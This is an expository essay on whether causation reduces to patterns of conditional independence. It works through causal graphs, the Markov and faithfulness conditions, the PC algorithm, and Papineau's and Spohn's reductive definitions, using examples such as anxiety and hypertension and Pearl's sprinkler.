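# Does causation reduce to patterns of conditional independence?

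## The question and the concepts it needs

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, as between smoking and lung cancer. Probability theory describes how often things go together and how much learning about one thing should change the odds of another. Some philosophers hold the reductive thesis, which says that facts about causation consist in nothing more than facts about probabilistic dependence and independence among variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a person's income or whether a window breaks. If the thesis is true, the probabilities determine all the causal facts.

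The thesis concerns general causes, as in the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. Whether Jane Doe's smoking caused her cancer is a separate question, because asbestos may have caused it instead, as the philosopher David Papineau notes in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025). Papineau counts it against the thesis that it leaves this question open. Most probabilistic theories don't try to answer it.

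### Why anyone would answer yes

Causation is hard to observe. On the reading of David Hume that Kistler gives in *Metaphysics of Causation* (2024), when a flame burns your hand, you can observe that the flame came first and touched the skin, but not that it made the burn happen. You expect the burn out of habit, because you have met flames and burns together before. Hume offered this as an account of why people judge that one thing causes another. Later philosophers turned it into an account of what causation is, regular succession, which faces counterexamples. Day regularly follows night, but night does not cause day. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though many smokers never get it. Probabilities can handle the smoking case, since a cause then only has to change the chance of its effect. Conditional independence is needed for cases where things go together although neither causes the other.

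Some sciences draw causal conclusions even though they cannot experiment. Sociologists cannot randomly assign children to rich parents, yet they infer how parental income affects exam results. Epidemiologists and econometricians use survey data in much the same way. Papineau asks what in the nature of causation makes this possible. If a causal structure simply is a pattern of correlations, it is no longer puzzling that scientists can infer causes from correlations.

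An older paper, Papineau's *Metaphysics over Methodology*, adds a motive from physics. The fundamental laws are symmetrical in time and causation is not, so the direction of causation has to come from something else, and Papineau hoped to find it in the probabilities. Papineau tried to explain only this direction, and took probabilistic laws for granted, with no account of how a law differs from an accidental run of frequencies. Statisticians have to estimate probabilities from finite samples, but philosophers in this debate assume that work is done and ask what the true probabilities would settle.

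### Probability and screening off

A probability distribution over some variables gives each combination of their values a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For a fair coin and a fair die, each of the twelve combinations gets 1/12. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B).

The coin and the die are independent, because learning how one fell leaves the odds for the other where they were. Variables that are not independent are dependent, or correlated; in this literature the two words usually mean the same. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X:

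P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives a medical example. Among people who have HIV, we would expect those who caught it through sex to be no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it some other way.

Z screens off X from Y if X and Y are correlated but become independent given Z. Papineau illustrates this with private schooling and good exam results, which might be correlated only because parental income affects both. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all families are rich, 80% of rich children and 20% of poor children go to private schools, and 70% of rich children and 30% of poor children do well in exams, whatever their school. Then 62% of privately educated children do well, against 38% of the rest. Within each income group, however, the figure is the same in both kinds of school (70% for the rich and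 30% for the poor), so income screens off schooling from results.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, without cycles, in which an arrow stands for direct causal influence. The influence is direct only relative to that set, since adding a variable in the middle makes it indirect. Kistler gives the example of an engine. Whether the engine is running (E) affects both friction (F) and the working of a cooler (C). Friction and the cooler each affect the temperature (T), which affects the reading on a thermometer (R).

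Three small shapes make up any such graph, and the engine graph contains all three. F → T → R is a chain. F ← E → C is a fork, where E is the common cause. In F → T ← C, the common effect T is a collider, a variable on a path with two of the path's arrows pointing into it.

In a chain or a fork, the outer variables normally correlate, and the middle one screens them off. In a collider, however, the outer variables may be independent until someone learns the value of the middle one. Papineau's example is smoking and overeating as causes of heart attacks. Even if the two habits are independent in the general population, they will correlate negatively among heart-attack patients, because a patient's overeating already accounts for the attack and leaves less reason to suspect smoking.

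For larger graphs there is a general rule, d-separation, which reads off the conditional independencies that a graph entails. A path is any run of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z d-separates X from Y if every path between them contains either

- a variable that is not a collider on that path and is in Z, or
- a collider that is not in Z and has no effect, direct or indirect, in Z.

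In the engine, E d-separates friction from the cooler. Conditioning on E blocks the path through the fork, and the collider T already blocks the other path. Conditioning on T as well would open that path and end the separation. So would conditioning on the thermometer reading R, because R is an effect of T and gives information about it.

What links the graph to the probabilities is the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of every variable that is not one of its effects. Once you know the temperature, for instance, the state of the cooler tells you nothing more about the thermometer reading. The condition has an equivalent form as a formula, in which PA(Xᵢ) stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of Xᵢ:

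P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | PA(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | PA(Xₙ))

For the engine this gives

P(E, F, C, T, R) = P(E) × P(F | E) × P(C | E) × P(T | F, C) × P(R | T)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* sets out the derivation. It first lists the variables so that causes come before effects. By probability theory alone, the joint distribution can then be written as a product in which each variable is conditional on all those before it, so the last factor for the engine would be P(R | E, F, C, T). Under the Markov condition, each variable needs to be conditional only on its parents. If each of the five variables has two values, the full distribution takes 31 separate numbers, and the factorised one takes 11.

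The Markov condition requires some variables to be independent but never requires any to be dependent. Two further conditions, minimality and faithfulness, do require dependencies. Minimality requires that removing any arrow from the graph would violate the Markov condition. If the colour of the engine's casing made no difference to anything, an arrow from colour to engine temperature would violate minimality, because the graph without that arrow would still satisfy the Markov condition. Faithfulness is stricter. It requires that the only independencies in the probabilities are those that the causal graph entails through the Markov condition. Suppose that friction heats the engine exactly as much as the cooler cools it. Temperature will then be independent of whether the engine is running, although the graph doesn't entail this independence. This violates faithfulness but not minimality,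 since every arrow is still needed to satisfy the Markov condition.

The last concept is causal sufficiency, a condition on the choice of variables. A set of variables is causally sufficient if it includes every common cause of two or more of its members. School type and exam results are not a causally sufficient pair, because parental income is a common cause of both and is left out. Papineau stresses that the requirement covers only common causes. A causally sufficient set can omit an intermediate step, or any of the many things that affect only exam results.

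### Equations and interventions

A graph shows which variables depend on which and says nothing about how. Structural equations do: they give each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, where the noise term is the combined influence on that variable of everything left out of the model. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) the example is a gas grill, simple enough to leave the noise out:

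Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob

Flame = Gas level × Igniter

Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, gas level, flame and meat take values from 0 to 3, and the other variables are 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable X to the value x, overriding its usual causes and affecting other variables only through X. We model it by replacing the equation for X with X = x. If someone holds the flame at 1 by other means, the second equation becomes Flame = 1. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3. If someone instead merely saw a flame at 1, with the igniter pressed and the equations intact, they could infer that the gas was low.

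### Inferring causes and being causes

Three claims are easy to confuse. The inference claim is that researchers can infer causes from independencies. The matching claim, which is stronger, is that causal structures and patterns of independence always vary together. The reductive thesis is that causal structures are nothing but those patterns.

Only the last of these claims is a reduction. The inference claim may be true even if causation is something other than patterns of independence, just as doctors can infer an infection from a fever although the two are different things. Kistler objects to regularity theories for this reason, arguing that they mistake a fallible sign of causation for causation itself. A perfect match would not be enough either, since causal structures might always produce their patterns of independence only because the world happens to work that way. Papineau reports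 that Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of the graphical work, called the possibility of causal inference "a gift from the gods", perhaps in jest. A reductionist cannot treat it as good luck. If causes just are patterns of independence, the two could not have failed to match, just as water could not have failed to be H₂O. The reductive thesis therefore requires the matching claim to be necessarily true.

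This is why the status of the Markov and faithfulness conditions matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views of the Markov condition. Pearl treats it as a theorem, which holds if structural equations fix each variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. The philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines treat it as something closer to an empirical assumption about well-chosen variables. They argue that a great many systems satisfy it and that experimenters already rely on it. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, which removes all the usual causes of taking it. If recovery still correlates with taking the drug, researchers conclude that the drug works. This inference assumes that the two would be independent if there were no causal link between them.

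Neither attitude establishes necessity as it stands. The theorem holds only where the noise terms are independent, which is an empirical assumption that could have been false. Faithfulness gives even less support for necessity, since the same entry treats it as a methodological rule that researchers should prefer a graph that entails the independencies they find over one that merely permits them. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't show that the other graph is impossible, as necessity would require.

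### From Reichenbach to the graphs

Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* appeared posthumously in 1956. Reichenbach wanted to explain the asymmetries of time, and thought that the statistics of ordinary events could give time a direction. The book introduced the term "screening off" and used it to define causation. On this definition, an event C causes a later event E if C raises the probability of E and no event earlier than or simultaneous with C screens the two off from each other.

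It also contained the Common Cause Principle. If A and B correlate positively and neither causes the other, there is a common cause C that raises the probability of each, and A and B are independent both given C and given its absence. A little algebra shows how such a C accounts for the correlation:

P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

With the invented school figures, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.06. This matches the data, in which 31% of all children both attend private schools and do well, 6 percentage points more than the 25% expected if the two were independent.

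Reichenbach called this pattern a conjunctive fork and based his account of the direction of time on it. Many correlated pairs of events are screened off by an earlier event and by no later one, while few or none are screened off only by a later one. Reichenbach proposed that the direction from cause to effect is the one in which these one-sided forks open. According to Glymour's *As Time Goes By*, he also held that a common effect usually screens off its causes from each other. The formula shows that this cannot be right when the causes are independent and the effect either happens or doesn't. If the common effect takes the place of C and screens off its causes, and each cause makes a difference to its probability, then the right-hand side is not zero. The causes must then be correlated, which contradicts their independence. Reichenbach had the useful asymmetry nearly backwards, since Glymour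 concludes that it is common effects whose statistics can settle a causal order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Reichenbach with the first fully developed probabilistic theory of causation, while Papineau begins with I. J. Good's papers of 1961–2 and Patrick Suppes's book of 1970. Good and Suppes differed in detail, but both held that an earlier quantity causes a later one if the two are positively correlated and no still earlier quantity screens them off. Suppes called an earlier event a "prima facie" cause of a later one if it raises the later one's probability, and a genuine cause if it also passes the screening-off test. In an example from Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* (2025), drinking strong Belgian beer causes both happiness this evening and a headache tomorrow. The happiness raises the probability of the headache, but the beer screens one off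 from the other, so the happiness is only a prima facie cause.

Nancy Cartwright changed the course of the discussion in 1979. A correlation between two factors can reverse when a third is taken into account. Kistler cites a study of thyroid disease in which smokers had a higher rate of survival over twenty years than non-smokers, but when the subjects were divided by age, smokers did worse in six of the seven groups, and in the seventh there was hardly any difference. Age must therefore be held fixed to assess the effect of smoking. But tar in the lungs must not be held fixed, because if smoking causes cancer through tar, holding tar fixed makes the correlation between smoking and cancer disappear. Deciding which factors to hold fixed requires causal knowledge. Cartwright's definition of causation therefore refers to causes on both sides, and most later theories followed it in giving up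 on reduction. Weinberger, however, thinks the possibility of a reduction is less settled than people commonly presume.

Work on causal graphs had several sources. The biologist Sewall Wright worked on causal models in the 1920s. Wolfgang Spohn defined direct causal dependence through conditional independence in a 1976 dissertation, without drawing any graphs. Pearl's group introduced the graphical methods from about 1985, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. One theorem of Pearl's, from 1988, comes close to what Reichenbach and Suppes had wanted. By this theorem, the probabilities single out one causal graph if the time order of the variables is known, every combination of values has some positive probability, there are no hidden common causes, and the Markov and minimality conditions hold. But "no hidden common causes" is a causal statement,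 and the Markov and minimality conditions concern the true causal graph. The theorem therefore shows how much can be learned about causes from probabilities when a good deal about causes is already assumed.

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines were content with that. They left causation undefined, much as statisticians leave probability undefined, and set about theorising with it.

### The rival accounts, and what would refute a reduction

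On reductive accounts, causal structure consists in the pattern of dependence and independence. Spohn gave a definition of this kind in *Bayesian Nets Are All There Is To Causal Dependence* (2001), but as a claim about our concept of causation, not about its metaphysics. Papineau defended another reductive account and later abandoned it.

On the interventionist account, which James Woodward has developed most fully, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. Correlations are then evidence about what interventions would do. The account isn't meant to define causation in non-causal terms, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause.

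Defenders of process accounts, chiefly Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, hold that causation consists in physical processes that carry and exchange something, such as energy or momentum. On this view, a cause and its effect are correlated in some cases but not in others.

A reduction would fail if two different causal structures could share all their probabilities, because they would then differ causally but not probabilistically. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they entail the same conditional independencies, as the chain F → T → R and its reversal, R → T → F, do. Such a pair does not by itself refute the reduction, since a further variable may distinguish the two graphs. Papineau asks whether God could read the causal facts off the correlations, given every variable rather than the handful that human researchers have.

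The reduction would also fail if a single structure could have probabilities that point to the wrong causes no matter how many variables were measured. Examples with few variables again prove little. Schooling and exam results mislead when taken alone, and adding parental income corrects the error. Papineau describes the reductionist's natural reply, which is to identify the true causal order with whatever pattern remains as more and more variables are added. A counterexample must therefore keep misleading however many are added. It need not be common or even actual, because a merely possible case refutes a claim about what causation is, even if a researcher could ignore it. Reductionists may answer that the misleading correlations are of the wrong sort and should not count, but they must then explain which sort does count without mentioning causes.

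## Anxiety, weight and blood pressure: reading causal direction from correlations

Suppose that among British adults anxiety and weight do not correlate with each other, but each correlates with hypertension. Papineau uses this example to show how correlations can reveal the direction of causation. Hypertension is unlikely to be a common cause of anxiety and weight, or a link in a causal chain between them, since either would normally make anxiety and weight correlate. That leaves the graph in which anxiety and weight both cause hypertension. We can infer this without knowing which condition came first or running an experiment. The reductive thesis looks strongest in cases like this, because the direction of causation seems to lie in the correlations themselves.

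Some invented numbers make the case exact. Let anxiety (A) and weight (W) be independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1, and let

H = W + A + noise

where the noise is also normal, has variance 1 and is independent of both. The variance of H is then 3, and A and W each have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with H. The partial correlation of A and W given H, which is the correlation that remains when H is held fixed, is

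(0 − 1/√3 × 1/√3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

Among people with the same blood pressure, then, the more anxious tend to weigh less. This is the collider effect again, as with smoking and overeating among heart-attack patients. For normally distributed variables, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence, so we can read every independence among the three variables from these figures. The only one is that A and W are independent when nothing is held fixed.

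The equation alone would not have given the causal direction. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, describe a device whose output voltage is the sum of two input voltages. One input also equals the output minus the other input, but the output does not cause the input.

### The PC algorithm

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines turned this reasoning into the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It takes a list of independencies and returns the causal graphs that could have produced them. It runs as follows on the present example.

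1. Join every pair of variables by a line without an arrowhead: A – W, A – H and W – H. This step assumes nothing about what causes what.
2. Remove lines. For each pair, look for a set of other variables given which the two are independent, trying the empty set first, then single variables, then larger sets. A and W are independent given the empty set, so their line goes. This assumes faithfulness, since an arrow between them could exist if its influence happened to be cancelled out. A and H correlate at 0.58, and at 0.71 given W, so their line stays, as does the line between W and H. Keeping a line assumes the Markov condition and causal sufficiency. If neither variable directly caused the other and no common cause were missing, some set of the measured variables would make them independent.
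3. Find the colliders. A and W are both joined to H but not to each other, and H was not in the set that made them independent. The algorithm therefore draws A → H ← W. This again assumes faithfulness, because if H were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and W should correlate.
4. Add any arrowheads that follow from those already drawn. Here there are no lines left to orient.

The Markov condition gives a second way to infer the collider. If H were in the middle of a chain or fork, with no arrow between A and W, A and W would be independent given H, but their partial correlation given H is −0.5.

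We can illustrate step 4 by adding a fourth variable, stroke, which depends only on hypertension and noise. Anxiety and weight are each independent of stroke given hypertension, so the algorithm joins stroke to hypertension alone. An arrow from stroke to hypertension would make hypertension a collider between anxiety and stroke, which step 3 has already ruled out, so the arrow must run from hypertension to stroke.

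An earlier algorithm by Spirtes and colleagues tested each pair of variables against every subset of the rest. The PC algorithm conditions only on variables still joined to one of the pair, so it needs far fewer tests when the true graph has few arrows. With 37 variables of three values each, conditioning on all the others at once would mean comparing frequencies across 3³⁵ combinations, and even a very large sample would contain only a fraction of them. Besides the three assumptions named in the steps, the proof that the algorithm works requires that everyone in the population has the same causal structure and that the statistical tests give the right answers. Spirtes and colleagues admit that real studies often fail to meet these assumptions, but argue that most published causal models need assumptions just as strong.

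Faithfulness does much of the work. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, considers three variables with the same single independence and asks which graphs the Markov condition alone would allow. It allows any graph that entails no independence missing from the data. There are seven of these without cycles: the collider, and the six that have an arrow between every pair. (Scheines counts nine, presumably including the two whose arrows run in a circle.) In one of the seven, hypertension raises both anxiety and weight, while anxiety lowers weight by exactly enough to hide the correlation:

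W = 0.5H − 0.5A + noise

With suitable noise, this graph generates the same probabilities as the original. Only faithfulness excludes it.

### A missing common cause

Papineau points out that social class (C) might make people both anxious and hypertensive, although anxiety does nothing to blood pressure. Suppose that

A = 0.8C + 0.6N

H = W + 1.25C + noise

where C, W and N are independent with variance 1, and the noise in H now has variance 0.4375. The variances and correlations of A, W and H are all exactly what they were before. Since the variables are normal, so is their whole joint distribution, and no test on these three variables could reveal the difference. The PC algorithm draws A → H as before, and this time it is wrong.

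If hidden common causes are allowed, anxiety may cause hypertension, share a hidden cause with it, or both, and the same goes for weight. But hypertension doesn't cause anxiety or weight in any of the graphs that Scheines draws for this case. If hypertension caused anxiety, whatever links weight to hypertension would also link weight to anxiety, and weight and anxiety would correlate, which they don't. So the correlations still show that treating hypertension would not relieve anxiety, though they no longer show that relieving anxiety would lower blood pressure.

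Scheines shows that when stroke is added as a fourth variable, hypertension causes stroke in every graph that fits the independencies, even when hidden common causes are allowed. If hypertension and stroke had a hidden common cause, hypertension would be a collider, and anxiety would correlate with stroke among people with the same blood pressure, which the independencies rule out.

A missing common cause can also make an indirect cause look direct. Spirtes and colleagues imagine a chemist who suspects that two reagents form a product directly as well as through a known intermediate. The chemist finds that the reagents still correlate with the product after controlling statistically for the intermediate's concentration, and reports a new mechanism. But impurities in the reagents affect both the intermediate and the product. The intermediate is a collider between reagents and impurities, so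 conditioning on it created the correlation. A second chemist, who chemically stops the intermediate from reacting, finds no correlation. For such cases, Spirtes and colleagues developed another algorithm, Fast Causal Inference, which does not assume causal sufficiency. It marks the end of a line with a circle where the data don't determine whether there is an arrowhead.

Reductionists can reply, as before, that the true causal order is the one that remains however many variables are added. In this example, adding class is not enough to establish that order. Anxiety and hypertension are independent given class, so the algorithm deletes the line between them, but it cannot orient the line between class and anxiety. The independencies fit equally well if anxiety lowers people's social class and class then affects blood pressure, which would make anxiety an indirect cause of hypertension. A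 variable that correlates with anxiety but not with class, such as a gene that makes people anxious, would settle the direction. Anxiety would then be a collider between the gene and class, so the arrow would have to run from class to anxiety. Papineau cites a theorem of Spirtes and colleagues that some possible further correlations would always resolve such a tie, but adds that those correlations may not actually exist.

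### Two definitions

If reality does supply them, Papineau shows, causation can be defined outright. The definition adapts an idea of the philosopher Daniel Hausman's. X causes Y if and only if

- X is correlated with Y,
- every variable that correlates with X also correlates with Y, and
- at least one variable correlates with Y but not with X.

In the original example, anxiety passes all three tests as a cause of hypertension. The two correlate, no variable in the set correlates with anxiety but not with hypertension, and weight correlates with hypertension but not with anxiety. Hypertension fails the second test as a cause of anxiety, because weight correlates with hypertension but not with anxiety. Anxiety and weight don't correlate, so neither passes the first test as a cause of the other.

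In the social-class version, the definition wrongly counts anxiety as a cause of hypertension if the only variables are anxiety, weight, hypertension and class. This is because every variable in that set that correlates with anxiety also correlates with hypertension. Adding the gene corrects the error, since the gene correlates with anxiety but not with hypertension. This works even if nobody measures class, which is why Papineau says that the definition needs no separate requirement of causal sufficiency. It does require every variable to have its own source of variation, meaning something that correlates with the variable but is independent of its other causes.

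Nothing guarantees that. Imagine a society in which social class completely determines how anxious people are. Anything that correlates with anxiety there also correlates with class, and therefore with hypertension, so the definition wrongly counts anxiety as a cause of hypertension. A reductionist might answer that two quantities which never vary separately are the same quantity, but that is hard to believe of a person's class and state of mind. Such a society may never exist, but its possibility counts against the reduction. Papineau has since given up the definition, mainly because a cause can influence its effect along two paths that cancel out, and now defends a theory based on laws and independent noise terms.

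Spohn starts from time order. Within a given set of variables, he takes a variable's direct causes to be the members of the smallest set of earlier variables conditional on which it is independent of all the other earlier ones. Each variable must have a date, as a particular person's income in 1998 does. Income and social status in general promote each other, so no acyclic graph could order them.

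Suppose doctors measure anxiety in January, weight in February and blood pressure in March. On Spohn's definition, weight has no direct causes in the set, because it is independent of anxiety. Blood pressure depends on anxiety given weight and on weight given anxiety, so both are direct causes of it. If the correlations stay the same but the doctors measure blood pressure in January, anxiety in February and weight in March, the definition makes blood pressure a cause of anxiety, and both of them causes of weight, because weight depends on each given the other. This is the graph with cancelling influences that faithfulness excluded earlier. Spohn's definition allows this graph because it does not assume faithfulness. It takes the direction of causation from the dates, and uses the correlations only to determine which earlier variables are direct causes. It therefore cannot explain the direction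 of time by the direction of causation, as Reichenbach hoped to do.

Whether one variable counts as a cause of another also depends on which variables are in the set. Anxiety is a direct cause of hypertension if social class is left out, but is not a cause at all once social class is included. Spohn finds it hard to accept this dependence as final, so he judges causal claims by a single net containing every variable needed to describe the whole of reality. A causal claim about a smaller set is correct if it also holds in that net.

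### Leaving causation undefined

Spirtes and colleagues accept nearly all of Spohn's mathematics, and his definition follows from their axioms as a theorem. But they leave causation undefined and treat the Markov condition as an axiom connecting causal structure with probability. They assume that causation is transitive, that nothing causes itself and that two events never cause each other. Many of their illustrations are electronic circuits, because almost anyone who reads a circuit's description will agree about what causes what in it. Scheines explains the arrows by what would happen under ideal manipulations, and readily admits that this is circular, because to manipulate something is to cause it to change.

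The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Alexander Gebharter defend this attitude. They compare causation to force in Newtonian physics, a theoretical concept that gets its content from the axioms of a theory and has no one-line definition. Physicists believe in forces because forces explain how bodies move. Similarly, they argue, we should believe in causal arrows because the arrows best explain two statistical phenomena, screening off and the collider effect, which the two call linking up.

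Schurz and Gebharter also prove that the core axioms alone have no empirical content. The Markov condition rules out no probability distribution, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables entails no independencies and so is compatible with any data. Testable predictions require stronger assumptions, such as versions of faithfulness. This is awkward for a reductionist who hopes to read causes off probabilities using the Markov condition alone, but less so for Schurz and Gebharter. On their view, causal structure need not be the same thing as a pattern of independence, just as a force is not the same thing as the acceleration it explains.

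### Why causes should fit the nets at all

A Bayesian net is a graph that satisfies the Markov and minimality conditions for some probabilities, whether or not its arrows stand for causes. Spohn's main argument starts from the claim that causal graphs are Bayesian nets, which Spirtes and colleagues have successfully defended. In one supposed counterexample, turning on a television's unreliable switch usually produces both sound and picture, but sometimes neither. Given that the switch is on, hearing sound makes a picture more likely, so the switch, their common cause, fails to screen them off. Spirtes and colleagues reply that the graph leaves out whether the circuit is closed, and that sound and picture are independent once this is taken into account.

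Spohn notices that whenever a causal graph is not a Bayesian net, their reply is to find a more detailed one that is. He is convinced by the replies but asks why the strategy should keep working. If causation were separate from Bayesian nets, it would be "incredible that we merely happen to find these refinements". He thinks there must be a general reason, and the only one he can find is that fitting into a sufficiently detailed Bayesian net is what we mean by causal dependence.

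Determinism could also explain why causes fit Bayesian nets. The Markov condition is a theorem for deterministic systems whose uncaused variables are independent of one another. As Glymour notes in *Causation and Statistical Inference* (2009), it still holds if some of those variables are unmeasured, provided each unmeasured one has only one direct effect. Such a system appears to involve chance only because some of its causes are left out. If most of the systems that scientists study are like this, their causes will fit Bayesian nets for a reason unrelated to the meaning of "cause".

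Spohn responds that this only moves the problem, because we have no satisfactory theory of deterministic causation to build on. The assumption that the uncaused variables are independent raises a further difficulty. Spirtes and colleagues describe it as partly substantive and partly a convention, since if such variables were correlated, they would conclude that the graph was incomplete and look for the missing link. To the extent that it is a convention, the fit between causes and nets is less of a discovery than it seemed, and Spohn's explanation becomes somewhat more plausible.

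Cartwright agrees that the fit between causal graphs and Bayesian nets needs explaining, but thinks the explanation shows that the fit is loose. Causes bring about their effects, so they usually show up in the frequencies. But one influence can mask another, and correlations can arise without causation. On this explanation, we should expect causal graphs to be Bayesian nets often, but not always. The record of successful replies supports nothing stronger, since finding a refinement in each disputed case does not show that one exists in every possible case. Spohn sets quantum entanglement aside as an apparent exception. He also concedes that if common causes which fail to screen off their effects were perfectly normal, as Cartwright maintains, his thesis "would simply be wrong". Cartwright's explanation therefore seems safer, unless refinements can remove all the exceptions she relies on.

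### The net of everything

Even if they can, Spohn's final verdict depends on a net that contains every variable, and on the right probabilities for it. He avoids objective chances because it is unclear whether economics or medicine has any, and because he finds it awkward to say that a chancy event was caused. He also thinks a theory of causation should explain chance, which he regards as a kind of partial determination. He relies instead on the subjective probabilities of someone with full information about the variables and the facts.

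Taken literally, that is too much information. Someone who knew the value of every variable would give each actual value a probability of 1, so learning one value could never change the probability of another. Every variable would then be independent of every other, and nothing would cause anything. The ideal observer has to know enough to have the right probabilities but not so much that they all become 0 or 1. The observer's knowledge could be limited to the chances or the laws, but Spohn wanted to avoid chances, and laws would need an account of their own. He admits in a footnote that his formulation does not settle whether the resulting probabilities are unique.

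The set of all variables causes trouble too. Suppose it contains a detailed physical description of each person's body at every moment. The state of the body just before a blood-pressure reading would probably make the reading independent of anxiety a month earlier. That is harmless by itself, since anxiety could still be an indirect cause. But the physical state of the brain a month earlier may also screen off anxiety from everything that came later, and then anxiety would not count as a cause at all. If two variables carry the same information, such as a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, either can do the screening off, so the definition no longer picks out a single smallest set. Leaving out redundant variables would help, but someone has to decide whether the anxiety or the brain state is redundant.

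Spohn himself calls the all-inclusive net and its probabilities "entirely ill-defined and speculative entities" and says that philosophers must try to make them less obscure. A more modest version of his idea avoids the worst of these problems. On this version, to call anxiety a cause of hypertension is to expect the arrow between them to remain as investigators add relevant variables. Epidemiologists argue about confounding in much the same way. But this version describes what people commit themselves to when they make a causal claim, rather than what causation is, and "relevant" may well mean causally relevant.

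The reductive thesis requires causal dependence to match the all-inclusive net as a matter of metaphysical necessity, and Spohn denies that it does. He claims only that causal dependence cannot turn out to differ from what the net shows, because no evidence would remain that could reveal the difference. He compares this claim with Hilary Putnam's thesis that an ideal scientific theory, one that took account of all possible evidence, could not turn out to be false.

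## Season, rain and sprinkler: different causal graphs with the same independencies

A standard example of Pearl's has five variables, which Spohn places in Southern California: the season, whether it rains during that season, whether the sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The season affects both rain and the sprinkler, each of these wets the pavement, and wetness makes it slippery:

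season → rain → wet

season → sprinkler → wet

wet → slippery

Suppose that the Markov condition and faithfulness both hold. Then all the independencies follow from these three:

- Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season.
- Wetness is independent of the season given rain and the sprinkler.
- Slipperiness is independent of the other three variables given wetness.

In the hypertension example, only one graph fit the independencies, assuming no common cause was missing. Under the same assumption, three graphs fit them here, and two are absurd.

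### Which arrows the independencies fix

Two variables are adjacent if an arrow joins them, in either direction. A collider is unshielded if the two variables whose arrows meet there are not adjacent. Verma and Pearl (1990) state in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits Morten Frydenberg with proving this theorem.

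The proof first shows that the independencies determine both features. No set of other variables can separate two adjacent variables, because conditioning on other variables cannot block the arrow between them. If two variables are not adjacent, conditioning on all their direct causes separates them. Now suppose that B is adjacent to both A and C, which are not adjacent to each other. The sets that separate A from C all exclude B if B is a collider between them, and all include B if it is not. The rest of the proof shows that no other feature of the graph affects the independencies, because when two graphs agree on both features, every unblocked path in one corresponds to an unblocked path in the other.

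In Pearl's example, five of the ten pairs of variables are separable, and the other five are the pairs that arrows join. The directions then follow as far as they can:

- **Rain – wet – sprinkler.** The season separates rain from the sprinkler, but the season and wetness together do not. Wetness is therefore a collider, and both arrows point into it.
- **Wet – slippery.** Wetness separates rain from slipperiness, so it is not a collider between them. Since the arrow from rain points into wetness, the arrow between wetness and slipperiness must point out of it.
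- **Rain – season – sprinkler.** The season separates rain from the sprinkler, so it is not a collider. That excludes only the graph in which both arrows point into the season.

Three possibilities remain for the season arrows:

rain ← season → sprinkler

rain → season → sprinkler

rain ← season ← sprinkler

In the second graph rain causes the season, and in the third the sprinkler does.

*Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) uses a shortcut due to the computer scientist David Chickering. Reversing an arrow leaves the independencies unchanged exactly when the two variables it joins have the same direct causes, not counting the arrow itself. The season has no causes in the graph, and rain has none besides the season, so the arrow from the season to rain can be reversed. The same is true of the arrow from the season to the sprinkler. But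 if we reverse either arrow, the season gains a direct cause that the variable at the end of the other arrow lacks, so reversing the other arrow too would change the independencies.

Besides sharing the same independencies, the three graphs can generate exactly the same probability distributions. For example, suppose that the four seasons are equally likely, and that the chance of rain is 90% in winter, 50% in spring and autumn, and 10% in summer. In the graph with the season first, the probability of a rainy winter is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. In the graph with rain first, it is the overall chance of rain, 50%, times the chance that it is winter given that it rains, 45%, which is also 0.225.

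A reductionist therefore gains nothing by using the whole probability distribution rather than just the independencies, unless something restricts the form of the structural equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the probabilities never narrow the choice of graph further than the independencies do if the variables are discrete and the equations can take any form, or if the equations are linear with normally distributed noise. Noise with other distributions can reveal the direction of causation, as a later section explains.

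### Equivalence classes and their sizes

Verma and Pearl represent each class of Markov equivalent graphs by a single partly directed graph, which they call a pattern. They start by keeping only the arrowheads at unshielded colliders, which here are the two that point into wetness. Then they add any arrowhead whose reversal would create a new unshielded collider or a cycle, which gives wet → slippery. The two lines from the season stay without arrowheads. We recover the members of the class by orienting those lines in every way that creates no new unshielded collider and no cycle. The PC algorithm also returns a graph of this kind.

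*Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) reports a computer count of every class for up to ten variables. With three variables there are 25 graphs in 11 classes. With five there are 8,782 classes, which have 3.3 members on average, so Pearl's example is typical. With ten variables the average is 3.7, and about 27.5% of classes have a single member, but these contain only about 7% of all graphs. The largest class consists of the graphs in which every pair of variables is adjacent. It has n! members for n variables, or more than 3.6 million when n is ten.

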